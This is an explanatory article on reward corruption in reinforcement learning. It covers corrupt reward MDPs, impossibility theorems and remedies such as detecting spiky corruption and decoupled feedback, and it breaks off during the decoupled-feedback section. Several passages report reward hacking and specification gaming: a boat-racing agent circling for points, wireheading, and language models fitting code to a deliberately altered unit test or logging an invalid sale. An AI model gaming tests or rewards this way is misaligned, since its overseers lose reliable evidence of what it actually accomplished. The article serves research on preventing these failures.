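# How richer feedback and quantilisation protect a learning agent from a corrupted reward signal

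## What is reward corruption, and how is it modelled?

Reward corruption is a mismatch between the reward signal a learning machine receives and the reward its designers intended. For example, a house-cleaning robot might have a sensor that scores the condition of the house, and learn to behave in whatever way brings the highest score. If the robot rolls into the shower, water short-circuits the sensor, and the score jumps to its maximum and stays there until the robot leaves. The robot then learns that staying in the shower brings the highest score, even though the house gets no cleaner.

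The showering robot comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who treated such errors as a single problem whatever their cause. They proved that no agent can cope with corrupted rewards in general, but that two remedies work under particular assumptions. One is feedback that lets the agent check a state's reward from other states, and the other is a random choice among many well-rewarded options. All of these proofs use one small mathematical model, so their value depends on what the model includes and omits.

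### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each moment the learner, or agent, is in some state, such as "in the kitchen". It takes an action, such as "go to the bathroom", enters the next state, and receives a number called the reward. A person may give the rewards, or a program may compute them from data. The agent tries to maximise its total reward.

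The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and possible rewards, together with a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function gives a number for each state. A designer who wants to reward an action, such as wiping the table, can add a state "table just wiped" and attach the reward to that, so defining rewards by state is only a minor restriction.

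A policy is a rule for picking actions. Everitt and colleagues let a policy depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards so far, because an agent that is still learning needs to use what it has already observed. An agent that already understands its environment can choose based on the current state alone. The policy can also include some randomness.

### Adding a corruption function

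A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is an MDP with one more part. Its reward function, written Ṙ with a dot, gives the true reward of each state, the one that the designers intend. The extra part is a corruption function C. It takes a state and the true reward there, and returns the reward that the agent actually receives:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

The hat marks the observed reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shower has the corruption function C(shower, r) = 1 for every r. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, C(kitchen, r) = r. The shower's function is about as bad as possible because it removes all information about the true reward. The robot reads 1 whether the true reward is 0 or 0.7. Corruption can also make the observed reward too low. If the sensor went dead in a cellar, C(cellar, r) would be 0 for every r, and the robot would have no incentive to clean there, however dirty the cellar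 was.

Everitt and colleagues note that listing the two reward functions side by side and dropping C gives an equivalent definition. Including C lets one state assumptions about it, for example that it leaves the reward unchanged in most states.

The agent sees states and observed rewards, but never the true reward. An ordinary learning algorithm treats R̂ as the true reward function, so it solves the wrong MDP, even if it solves it perfectly. To represent what the agent does not know, Everitt and colleagues use a class of CRMDPs, a set of environments with one for each combination of the transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions considered possible. The agent knows the class but not which of its environments it is in.

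### Why corruption is harder than noise

Most reinforcement learning algorithms tolerate noisy rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) states the usual condition, that the noisy reward for an action in a state varies around a mean equal to the true expected reward. Averaging many readings therefore reduces the error. Suppose the kitchen's true reward is 0.6 and single readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.02, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.002. In the shower, where the true reward is 0, the average is 1 after one reading and still 1 after 10,000, so further visits only make the wrong value seem better supported.

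Part of the literature, including the 2025 paper just mentioned, uses "corruption" differently. In this work, the learner has a fixed probability at every step of receiving an arbitrary value instead of a draw from the true reward distribution. The arbitrary values may be extreme enough to ruin a plain average, but a more robust estimate can limit the damage as long as most readings from each state are uncorrupted. That condition fails in the shower example, where every reading is corrupted.

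Experiments on language models have tested the difference. The setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker (a program, or another model) marks each answer 1 or 0 and the model trains on those marks. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write ρ⁺ for the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, then

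average observed reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

With both rates at 20%, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. This reward is biased, so it fails the condition for noise given above. Right answers still earn more on average, though, and a learner that compares answers with each other needs little more than that. One model in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, against 75.85% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% in the same study. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives that, when tests alone score the answers, flips with a probability p below one half shrink the expected learning update by a factor of 1 − 2p but preserve its direction. It adds that this result holds for one flipping rule, not for faulty checkers in general.

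In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random flips in the checker's verdicts slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models still reasoned more or less correctly, but they put "Certainly" in front and levelled off below the accuracy of a clean run. When it was "python", they began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepted at the start of training was a poor predictor of the damage, since even a very low share could lead to total collapse.

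Systematic errors that made the reward too low did much less harm. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and kept improving. An error like this matters little when the agent can earn the same reward in other ways. The shower is more dangerous because its reward is persistently too high and the agent can reach it at any time.

### Several failures, one model

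The definition of a CRMDP doesn't depend on why a reading is wrong, so it covers badly specified scores as well as wet sensors. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. The game counted the targets correctly, but the count was the wrong measure of racing performance. In a CRMDP, the true reward depends on how the boat does in the race, and the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop.

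The model covers wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward channel and sets it to the maximum. In the states after the takeover, the observed reward is far from the true one. The model also covers misread human actions. If an agent infers rewards from what a person does, and in one state always mistakes an action for a wish to stay there, the inflated value it infers is treated as the observed reward.

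*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the two rewards of a CRMDP as "exactly analogous" to what other researchers call the proxy reward and the true reward. The CRMDP covers both tampering, where the agent interferes with the machinery that produces the reward, and gaming, where it scores too highly without any interference. Some researchers distinguish the two, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues argue that the line is not sharp. If the effects of tampering show up in the state, a reward function could in principle penalise all of it, so a failure to penalise tampering is a flaw in the reward function like any other.

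*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a recent example with language models. The researchers took programming problems and had a language model alter one unit test in each, so that the test expected a subtly wrong output. The tested models had three attempts at each problem and saw the expected and actual outputs after every attempt. In the default version they could also give up with a "bailout" command. A correct program fails the altered test, so a model that submits a program passing every test has fitted its code to the faulty one. Easy and hard programming problems make up two of the suite's eight settings, and the other six include a sales agent that can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. Every frontier model tested exploited the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight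 settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning appears to increase specification gaming. In four pairs of open-weight models, the trained version gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the version before training.

In CRMDP terms, a program that satisfies the faulty test is a corrupt state, because it gets full marks every time but its true reward is low. The comparison is inexact because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues examined finished models, which were pursuing a score named in their task but no longer learning from it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies the same principle, using unit tests that contradict the written specification, so any pass means the model took a shortcut.

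### Measuring the damage

An agent's own score is useless as a measure of how well it copes with corruption, since the robot in the shower has a perfect one. Everitt and colleagues use regret, which is the true reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. Let G(μ, π, t) be the expected sum of true rewards up to step t when policy π runs in environment μ from a given starting state. Then

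Reg(μ, π, t) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′, t) − G(μ, π, t)

The competing policy π′ has an unfair advantage because it is chosen with full knowledge of μ. A policy's worst-case regret over a class of environments is its largest regret in any member of the class. Time-averaged regret is regret divided by t, and the theorems mostly concern its limit as t grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does this limit, and a limit of 0 means that the agent does as well in the long run as any policy could.

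A simple example has two states, a kitchen and a shower. The robot starts in the kitchen and can stay put or change rooms at every step. It observes a reward of 0.6 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Two different environments produce these observations. In one, the shower is corrupt and its true reward is 0. In the other, the sensor is accurate and the designers value the robot's presence in the shower at 1, perhaps because they want it cleaned.

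| Environment | True reward, kitchen | True reward, shower | Regret after 100 steps if the robot moves to the shower | Regret after 100 steps if it stays in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower corrupt | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Shower sound | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Over this class of two environments, moving to the shower has a worst-case regret of 60, or 0.6 per step, and staying in the kitchen has a worst-case regret of 40, or 0.4 per step. The robot cannot find out which row of the table it is in by walking back and forth, because its readings are the same in both. Worst-case regret also does not depend on how likely each environment is. If the sound shower were a one-in-a-thousand possibility, the kitchen policy would still have a worst-case regret of 40. This measure is pessimistic, but a bound on it holds in whichever environment the agent is in.

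Dividing regret by time means that reward lost during learning counts for less the longer the agent runs. Suppose the shower is corrupt and the robot spends ten steps there before it returns to the kitchen for good. It loses 6 units of true reward, which is 0.06 per step after 100 steps and 0.0006 after 10,000, and the limit is zero. Time-averaged regret therefore measures an agent's long-run performance, and it is a poor guide where a few bad steps could do irreparable harm.

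### What the model takes for granted

In the conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues say that they restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1 to simplify the exposition, and that the results hold more generally. The results do depend on the other idealisations, which reappear in the paper's list of open questions.

The model has finitely many states. A robot in a house with ten rooms, for example, can visit them all and can pick one at random from the complete list. An agent with infinitely many states can do neither, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it has not. The difficulty is much the same for a language model whose "states" are possible answers, because even with a cap on length there are far more answers than anyone could sample.

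The agent also gets a correct signal of which state it is in. The robot may misjudge the shower's value, but it can always tell when it is in the shower. If steam on the camera made the shower look like the kitchen, even a robot with the right values for both rooms could end up in the wrong one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) drops this assumption and allows both the reward and the next-state signal to take arbitrary values, each with its own fixed probability at each step. Because these errors occur at random, the paper does not cover a camera that steams up on every visit to the shower.

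Finally, in this model corruption does not change over time, and a state gives the same reading on every visit. If the first soaking instead ruined the sensor for good, so that it read 1 in the kitchen too, one could often keep the corruption function constant by splitting the state into "kitchen, sensor intact" and "kitchen, sensor ruined". The model would then have more states, many of them corrupt, and the agent would have to be able to tell the two kitchens apart. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions alter the corruption function, as they would if the agent built a "delusion box" around itself to control what it observes.

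A rising error rate does not by itself violate this last assumption. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step. The checker's rule did not change, but the models had learned to give the wrong answers that it accepted.

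## Why does the problem have no solution without assumptions, and why is careful inference not enough?

If any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, no learning rule does well in every environment. Everitt and colleagues proved this by pairing each environment with one that looks the same to the agent but has the opposite true rewards. They also showed that an agent that reasons carefully about corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, even under assumptions that make the problem much easier.

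### The mirror argument

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of environments contains every true reward function and every corruption function on those values. The No Free Lunch theorem, which takes its name from older theorems about optimisation, then holds for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps t:

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

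Even the best policy is therefore at most twice as good as the worst one.

The proof starts from any environment μ in the class and builds its mirror μ⁻. The transitions stay the same, but the true rewards are upside down, and the corruption function makes up for it:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s)

C⁻(s, r) = C(s, 1 − r)

Because the values are evenly spaced, 1 − r is an allowed reward whenever r is, and because the class contains all functions, it contains the mirror too. In state s of the mirror the agent observes

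C⁻(s, Ṙ⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

which is exactly what it observes in μ. A policy chooses actions from the states, actions and observed rewards so far, so it behaves the same way in both environments and visits the same states equally often. At each step its true reward in μ and its true reward in μ⁻ add up to 1. Over t steps, then,

G(μ, π, t) + G(μ⁻, π, t) = t

Now let M be the highest return that any policy can earn in μ, and m the lowest. The worst policy for μ has a regret of M − m. Take μ to be the environment in which this difference is greatest, so that M − m is also the largest worst-case regret in the whole class. The best return in the mirror is t − m, because the policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻. The regret of π is therefore

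- M − G(μ, π, t) in μ
- (t − m) − (t − G(μ, π, t)) = G(μ, π, t) − m in the mirror

These two numbers add up to M − m for any π, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2, which proves the theorem.

For example, suppose the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and a robot goes to either the kitchen or the shower at every step. It observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Either both readings are right, or both are reversed and the kitchen is the room worth 1. If the robot spends x of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − x if the readings are right and x if they are reversed. Staying in either room the whole time therefore has a worst-case regret of 100. Alternating between the rooms gives a regret of 50 in both cases, and no other division of the time lowers the worst case.

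Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a robot that gives up the shower for baking cakes. The robot then has to consider that the cake reward might be false and the shower reward genuine. They don't find the theorem surprising, because when the class includes every corruption function, nothing connects observed reward to true reward.

The paper's summary, "no agent can outperform a random agent", is stronger than the factor-of-two result. Suppose the robot moves by pressing one of 100 buttons, of which 99 lead to the kitchen and one to the shower. A robot that presses buttons at random spends 99% of its time in the kitchen and loses 99 out of 100 if the shower is the room worth 1. A robot that knows the buttons can toss a fair coin between the rooms and lose at most 50, so knowledge of the building can still help even though the rewards are useless. The summary is correct for averages,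 though. Since the returns in μ and μ⁻ add up to t, every policy earns exactly t/2 on average over the pair, however it responds to the rewards it observes.

A later theorem, by Skalse and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about a fixed proxy reward instead of a learning agent. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, the theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy is either trivial (it ranks all policies equally) or equivalent to the true reward. With only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, under a mild condition on how the policies differ. So this impossibility also depends on an assumption, in this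 case about the range of behaviour available to the agent.

A little knowledge about the corruption is enough to break the symmetry behind the mirror argument. A sound sensor has C(s, r) = r, and its mirror image, C⁻(s, r) = 1 − r, inverts every reward, so the mirror of a world without corruption is a world in which every sensor is faulty. If the designers know that even one state is uncorrupted, or that only a few states are corrupt, they can exclude that mirror from the class of possible worlds. The proof then no longer applies, though this does not show that the agent can do well.

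### Assumptions that make the problem easier

Everitt and colleagues base all their positive results on an assumption they call limited reward corruption. The designers know that the sensor reads correctly in a set of safe states, which may be empty. All other states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The assumption places no limit on corruption if no state is safe and q is the total number of states, and it rules out corruption if every state is safe or q is 0.

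Safe states are a fairly realistic assumption. Everitt and colleagues have in mind a robot back in the laboratory, where engineers have made virtually certain that nothing interferes with its rewards. The bound q on the number of corrupt states is harder to justify, because designers must allow for faults they have not found yet and because the count depends on how long a fault lasts. In a house with ten rooms, a leak that affects the sensor only in the shower corrupts one state. If a soaking ruins the sensor for good, there are twenty states, since the robot can be in each room with an intact or a ruined sensor, and at least ten of them are corrupt.

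For their second negative result, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the environment is easy, in three respects:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. There are no traps.
- In every state, some action keeps the agent where it is.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The condition on rewards requires that, when the n risky states are ranked by true reward, the lowest has a reward of at least 1/n, the next at least 2/n, and so on up to the highest, which must have a reward of 1. Five risky rooms with true rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 just meet it. Without such a condition, one corrupt state might have a high true reward but an observed reward of 0, while every other state has a true and observed reward of 0. An agent could not reasonably be expected to find the one good state.

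Assuming that there are no traps is a strong assumption for a physical robot, which can fall down the stairs. Everitt and colleagues concede that the ability to stay put typically fails outside toy problems and bandits, which are problems with a single state and a repeated choice among actions. They include it partly for convenience and partly because a negative result is stronger if the agent fails even in an easy environment. They are more hopeful about the supply of reward. Rewards in practice are often sparse, but there are usually many ways to earn them, so some weaker version of the condition may often hold. They don't assume high rewards in the safe states, because that would make the problem too easy.

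### Two Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability b(μ) for every environment in the class, and revises it as observations come in. Everitt and colleagues compare two such agents, and require that both give every environment in the class some positive probability. The observed-reward agent picks the policy that maximises

Σ b(μ) × (expected total observed reward of π in μ)

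and the true-reward agent picks the policy that maximises

Σ b(μ) × (expected total true reward of π in μ)

where each sum runs over all the environments in the class. With a long time ahead of them, both typically begin by exploring, since information gathered early pays off for the rest of the run. They differ in what they do with it. The observed-reward agent goes wherever the reading is highest, even if it has worked out that the reading is false. The true-reward agent has no use for a false reading. If it concludes that the shower's 1 is probably a short circuit, it stays out of the shower.

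Both agents are idealisations that are infeasible to compute in most practical settings, but they correspond to real methods. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that continually updates its estimate of the reward each action leads to, converges to the observed-reward agent's behaviour in simple settings. Everitt and colleagues regard cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from their actions, as one attempt to build a true-reward agent.

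It is natural to expect the true-reward agent to cope. It is pursuing the right goal, it knows that at most q states are corrupt, and it knows that the environment is easy. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless proved that for any q above 1, and any number n of risky states that is at least q, there is a class of environments satisfying all these assumptions in which both agents have a worst-case time-averaged regret of

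1 − 1/n

In an easy environment, every risky state has a true reward of at least 1/n, so an agent that settles in one loses at most 1 − 1/n per step. This limit is 0.8 with five risky states and 0.999 with a thousand.

### How both agents fail

The construction has n risky states and n actions. Action k takes the agent to state k from anywhere, so the agent can reach any risky state in one step and stay there by repeating the action. The possible rewards are 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. The true rewards satisfy the condition on the supply of reward, and any two risky states may be corrupt. The observed rewards also look like those of an easy environment, and at least one risky state has the minimum observed reward. Any safe states have a true reward of 1/n, so the agent gains nothing by retreating to them.

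Each state gives the same reading on every visit, so once the agent has visited every state, it has all the evidence it will ever get. One state, s\*, now has the highest expected true reward by the agent's estimate. If enough time remains, the agent goes to s\* and stays there. This choice is disastrous if the environment gives the same readings but s\* has the lowest possible true reward.

If s\* shows the lowest reading, no corruption is needed, because the reading can be correct. Otherwise, take a state s′ that shows the lowest reading, and suppose that s\* and s′ are both corrupt, as q permits, and that all other readings are correct. Let s\* have a true reward of 1/n and s′ a true reward of 1. The environment is still easy, since this amounts to swapping s\* and s′ and then raising the reward of s′ to 1. The readings haven't changed, so the agent still goes to s\* and earns 1/n per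 step, while a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment would go to s′ and earn 1.

Five rooms show both agents going wrong.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if all readings are right | True reward if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt | True reward if rooms 1 and 4 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
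| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The observed-reward agent settles in room 5 and loses 0.8 per step if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt. Suppose the true-reward agent believes that faulty sensors tend to report the maximum reward. If it thinks room 5's true reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, its expected reward there is 0.6, so it moves to room 4, where it expects close to 0.8. That choice is sensible given its beliefs, but it loses 0.8 per step if rooms 1 and 4 are the corrupt ones. A different prior might have led it to a different room, but there would also be an environment in which that room was a bad choice.

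The example includes corruption in room 1 so that it satisfies the assumptions. With these readings, if only room 5 were corrupt and its true reward were 0.2, two of the five rooms would have a true reward of 0.2 and none would have 1, so the environment would no longer count as easy.

For the true-reward agent, the theorem requires a condition on the prior. In at least one environment, once the agent has seen every state, a single state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Otherwise the agent might be indifferent between several states, and the proof would not determine where it ends up. Everitt and colleagues add that, for any non-trivial class, the priors that fail this condition have measure zero in the space of possible priors. Some very uniform priors do fail it, because the agent still has no preferred state after seeing the readings. The observed-reward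 agent needs no such condition, because the class can be built so that exactly one state shows a reading of 1, and the agent then prefers that state.

### How much the second theorem proves

The theorem shows that bad classes exist, but other classes satisfy the same assumptions without being bad. Suppose the designers of the five-room house know that faults can only lower a reading. At least three rooms have a true reward of 0.6 or more, and at most two rooms are corrupt, so at least one room shows a correct reading of 0.6 or more. The observed-reward agent goes to the room with the highest reading, where the true reward is at least as high as the reading. It therefore loses at most 0.4 per step, and nothing if some room reads 1. This bound depends on the direction of errors, which neither assumption restricts.

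The result is also about the worst environment in a class. If all the readings in the table are right, the observed-reward agent has no regret in the long run. The true-reward agent by definition maximises expected true reward under its prior, so if the prior is a fair description of the world, no policy does better on average. A defender of Bayesian methods could argue that an agent should not plan around the environment where rooms 1 and 4 are corrupt, because its probability may be one in a million.

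This defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the prior. The readings from five rooms cannot correct a mistaken belief about how sensors fail, because further visits only repeat them. Everitt and colleagues describe the agent as ending up preferring whichever observed reward value its prior associates with high true reward, and the agent cannot check that association. If the designers knew exactly how observed reward depends on true reward, they could correct the reward function themselves, and the theorem would be irrelevant.

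Suppose a robot in an easy environment with five risky rooms ignored its sensor, picked a risky room at random and stayed there. The true rewards of those rooms average at least (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, so the robot would lose at most 0.4 per step in expectation, whichever rooms were corrupt. In the worst case, either Bayesian agent loses twice as much, 0.8 per step. With a thousand rooms, the worst-case loss per step is about 0.5 for the random robot and 0.999 for the Bayesian agents. Under the same assumptions, an agent that chooses at random among only the well-rewarded states can do much better still, provided corrupt states are rare.

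### Limits on the size of errors

Instead of limiting the number of corrupt states, we could make the simpler assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small ε in any state. An agent that maximises observed reward then loses at most 2ε per step, because its true reward is at most ε below what it observes, and the best policy's true reward is at most ε above what that policy would observe. With ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption but dropped it because all their motivating examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so ε would have to be 1 and the bound would rule nothing out.

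*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a newer assumption from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy (some existing way of behaving) encounters. Elsewhere, the two may differ without limit. If a robot following the reference policy never enters the shower, the assumption can hold whatever the sensor reads there.

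This is more realistic than a small error everywhere, and therefore weaker. On this definition, reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' method guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, but according to the 2026 paper, that guarantee is weak against a proxy that an adversary has chosen.

### A budget for corruption

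A large literature on corruption-robust learning assumes a limit on the total corruption over time. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) divides learning into K episodes of H steps, with a fresh start after each. In C of the episodes, an adversary may change the rewards and transitions arbitrarily. The learner knows neither C nor which episodes are affected. Ordinary algorithms are vulnerable because they do most of their exploring early, so an adversary that corrupts the early episodes can leave them with wrong conclusions that they never recheck.

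The remedy is to run several learners side by side, each with its own sample of the episodes. Learner number ℓ receives an episode with a probability of roughly 1 in 2^ℓ. If there are 16 corrupted episodes, learner 4 can expect about one of them in its sample, which is too few to mislead it badly. Learners with small samples are slower but harder to fool, and they restrict the actions open to the faster ones. With S states, A actions and T = KH steps in all, the regret is at most of the order of

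(C + 1) × (√(SAT) + AS(C + S))

leaving out logarithms and powers of H. For a fixed C, this grows like √T, so the regret per step goes to zero.

A budget helps because it makes repeated readings informative. Suppose the errors in the robot's readings can add up to at most 50 over its lifetime. A room that reads 1 on a thousand visits must then have an average true reward of at least 0.95. A permanent fault in the shower, with an error of 1 on each visit, would use up the budget in 50 visits.

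For the same reason, a budget doesn't help against the faults a CRMDP describes. If the shower's sensor is always wrong, the rewards are corrupted in every episode, so C = K. Lykouris and colleagues show that regret on the order of CH is unavoidable. Their adversary watches the learner's policy during the first C episodes and removes the reward from every action except the one the learner is least likely to choose. When C = K, CH is the total number of steps, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing.

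Later work has improved the bounds without changing this. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, report that the best known regret over K episodes against a fixed underlying environment is of order √K plus the total corruption, with a matching lower bound. They note that a large deviation at a single state therefore makes regret grow in proportion to K if it recurs in every episode. Their model removes the penalty for transitions that deviate at a few fixed steps of each episode. It doesn't apply to the showering robot, because it measures regret by the losses the learner observes and includes no hidden true reward that they could misrepresent.

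The same dependence on the budget appears in bandits. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies problems in which the reward is a linear function of d features of the chosen action. The adversary sees the action and its clean reward before deciding whether to interfere, so it can wait to use its budget until the learner tries an action that it rarely picks. Standard estimators give rare observations extra weight, so if the learner picks an action once in 100 rounds, one unit of corruption shifts the estimate by about 100. The corruption term in the paper's regret bound matches a known lower bound proportional to d × C, so even an optimal algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the budget C.

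An agent can also learn without a finite corruption budget. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, each reading is corrupt with a fixed probability ε below one half, so the number of corrupt readings grows without limit. The algorithm still learns how much reward each action leads to, with a lasting error of order √ε, and the paper proves that no method can avoid an error of that order. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1. As with a finite budget, most readings from each state must still be uncorrupted in the long run, a condition that a permanent fault violates.

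### Corruption that stands out

An agent might instead recognise a permanent fault by comparing a state with its neighbours. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those around them. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between states, and the model assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance. If two readings do, at least one of them must be false.

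To decide which, Mancuso and colleagues measure how badly each state conflicts with others, either by counting the conflicts or by adding up their sizes. They call an environment spiky if every corrupt state has a higher score, measured against the sound states alone, than any sound state has when measured against all states. A simple procedure then finds the corrupt states:

1. Rank all states by their total conflict, highest first.
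2. Go down the list. If a state conflicts with any state not yet marked as corrupt, mark it.
3. Stop at the first state without such a conflict.

The procedure works because the definition puts all the corrupt states at the top of the list. The procedure marks each corrupt state because it conflicts with some sound state. After that, only sound states are left, and these cannot conflict with each other.

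One test environment is a five-by-five grid. The true reward is 10 at the goal in one corner and falls to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. Each corrupt corner is next to a cell with an observed reward of 6, a difference of 5 over a distance of one step, and conflicts with eight uncorrupted cells in total. An uncorrupted cell can conflict only with the two corrupt corners, so the corrupt cells are easy to identify.

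An agent that knows which states are corrupt may still not know their true rewards, but the sound states limit what those rewards can be. If rewards differ by no more than the distance between states, a corrupt state at distance 2 from a sound state with a reward of 7 has a true reward between 5 and 9. Mancuso and colleagues give each state the lowest reward consistent with all the sound states. They prove that a policy that scores best on these rewards is also optimal for the true reward if at least one truly optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. The lowest rewards never exceed the true ones and equal them in sound states, so the chosen policy earns at least as much true reward as the optimal policy that avoids corrupt states. Mancuso and colleagues call the assumption that a truly optimal policy avoids every corrupt state very strong, particularly where chance can carry the agent into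 one.

In the grid, an agent using an ordinary learning algorithm went to a corrupt corner and averaged 73 in observed reward but 48 in true reward. With the detection procedure added, it reached 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but needed about 57,000 episodes instead of 31,000. In a second grid, the optimal route had to pass through corrupt cells, so the proof didn't apply, but the agent again reached 64, in about 94,000 episodes instead of 45,000. Both grids are tiny and built to be spiky, so the results show that the method can work, but they show little about how often real faults look like this.

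Whether the procedure finds the faults depends mostly on the distance function. If the designers make the distances too large, hardly any readings conflict and faults go unnoticed. If they make them too small, genuine differences look like faults, such as the jump in a task whose true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 one step away. An error that spreads smoothly over a whole region is just as hard to handle, because the false readings agree with each other and conflict with correct ones mainly at the border. The version of the procedure that runs during learning needs the even stronger assumption that corrupt states stand out within every path the agent might take.

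Mancuso and colleagues describe smooth rewards with spiky corruption as a particularly strong prior for a Bayesian agent. In the five-room house, the true-reward agent failed because nothing connected the value of one room to the value of another, so any two rooms could be swapped without the agent being able to tell. A distance between rooms provides a connection that careful inference can use. Mancuso and colleagues also suggest an approach for when the limits on a corrupt state's reward remain wide. If a supervisor can reveal a state's true reward, but only at some cost, the agent could ask about the state whose answer would most reduce its possible regret. They did not test this idea.

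## How does richer feedback let an agent find the true reward?

The true-reward agent failed in the five-room house because it could learn a room's reward only by being in that room, where any fault in the room would affect the reading. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". If the robot doubts the shower's reward of 1, it can't use readings from other rooms to check it.

The work on spiky corruption connects the rooms by assuming that neighbouring rooms have similar rewards. Everitt and colleagues instead change the data the agent receives. Suppose the robot can go to the kitchen and ask a person what standing in the shower is worth. Its sensor is dry in the kitchen, so the answer gives it a second reading of the shower's reward that the short circuit cannot affect.

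### Rewards observed from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled reinforcement learning, because the state whose reward the agent learns need not be the state it is in. The formal model keeps the states, actions, transitions and true reward function Ṙ of a CRMDP. In place of the corruption function it has a collection of observed reward functions, one for each state the agent can be in. R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward of s′ as the agent observes it from s. At every step in state s, the agent receives a pair:

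⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩

The environment draws s′ at random from all the states. If the agent cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, the second entry is a blank, #. In the kitchen, the robot might receive ⟨shower, 0⟩ at one step and ⟨cellar, #⟩ at the next. These readings only give the robot information, and at each step it still earns the true reward of the room it is in.

Everything the robot can observe about rewards fits into a square table, with a row for each state it can be in and a column for each state it can learn about. In an ordinary CRMDP, only the diagonal contains numbers. Decoupled feedback fills in some of the other entries. An entry is false if it differs from the true reward of its column's state.

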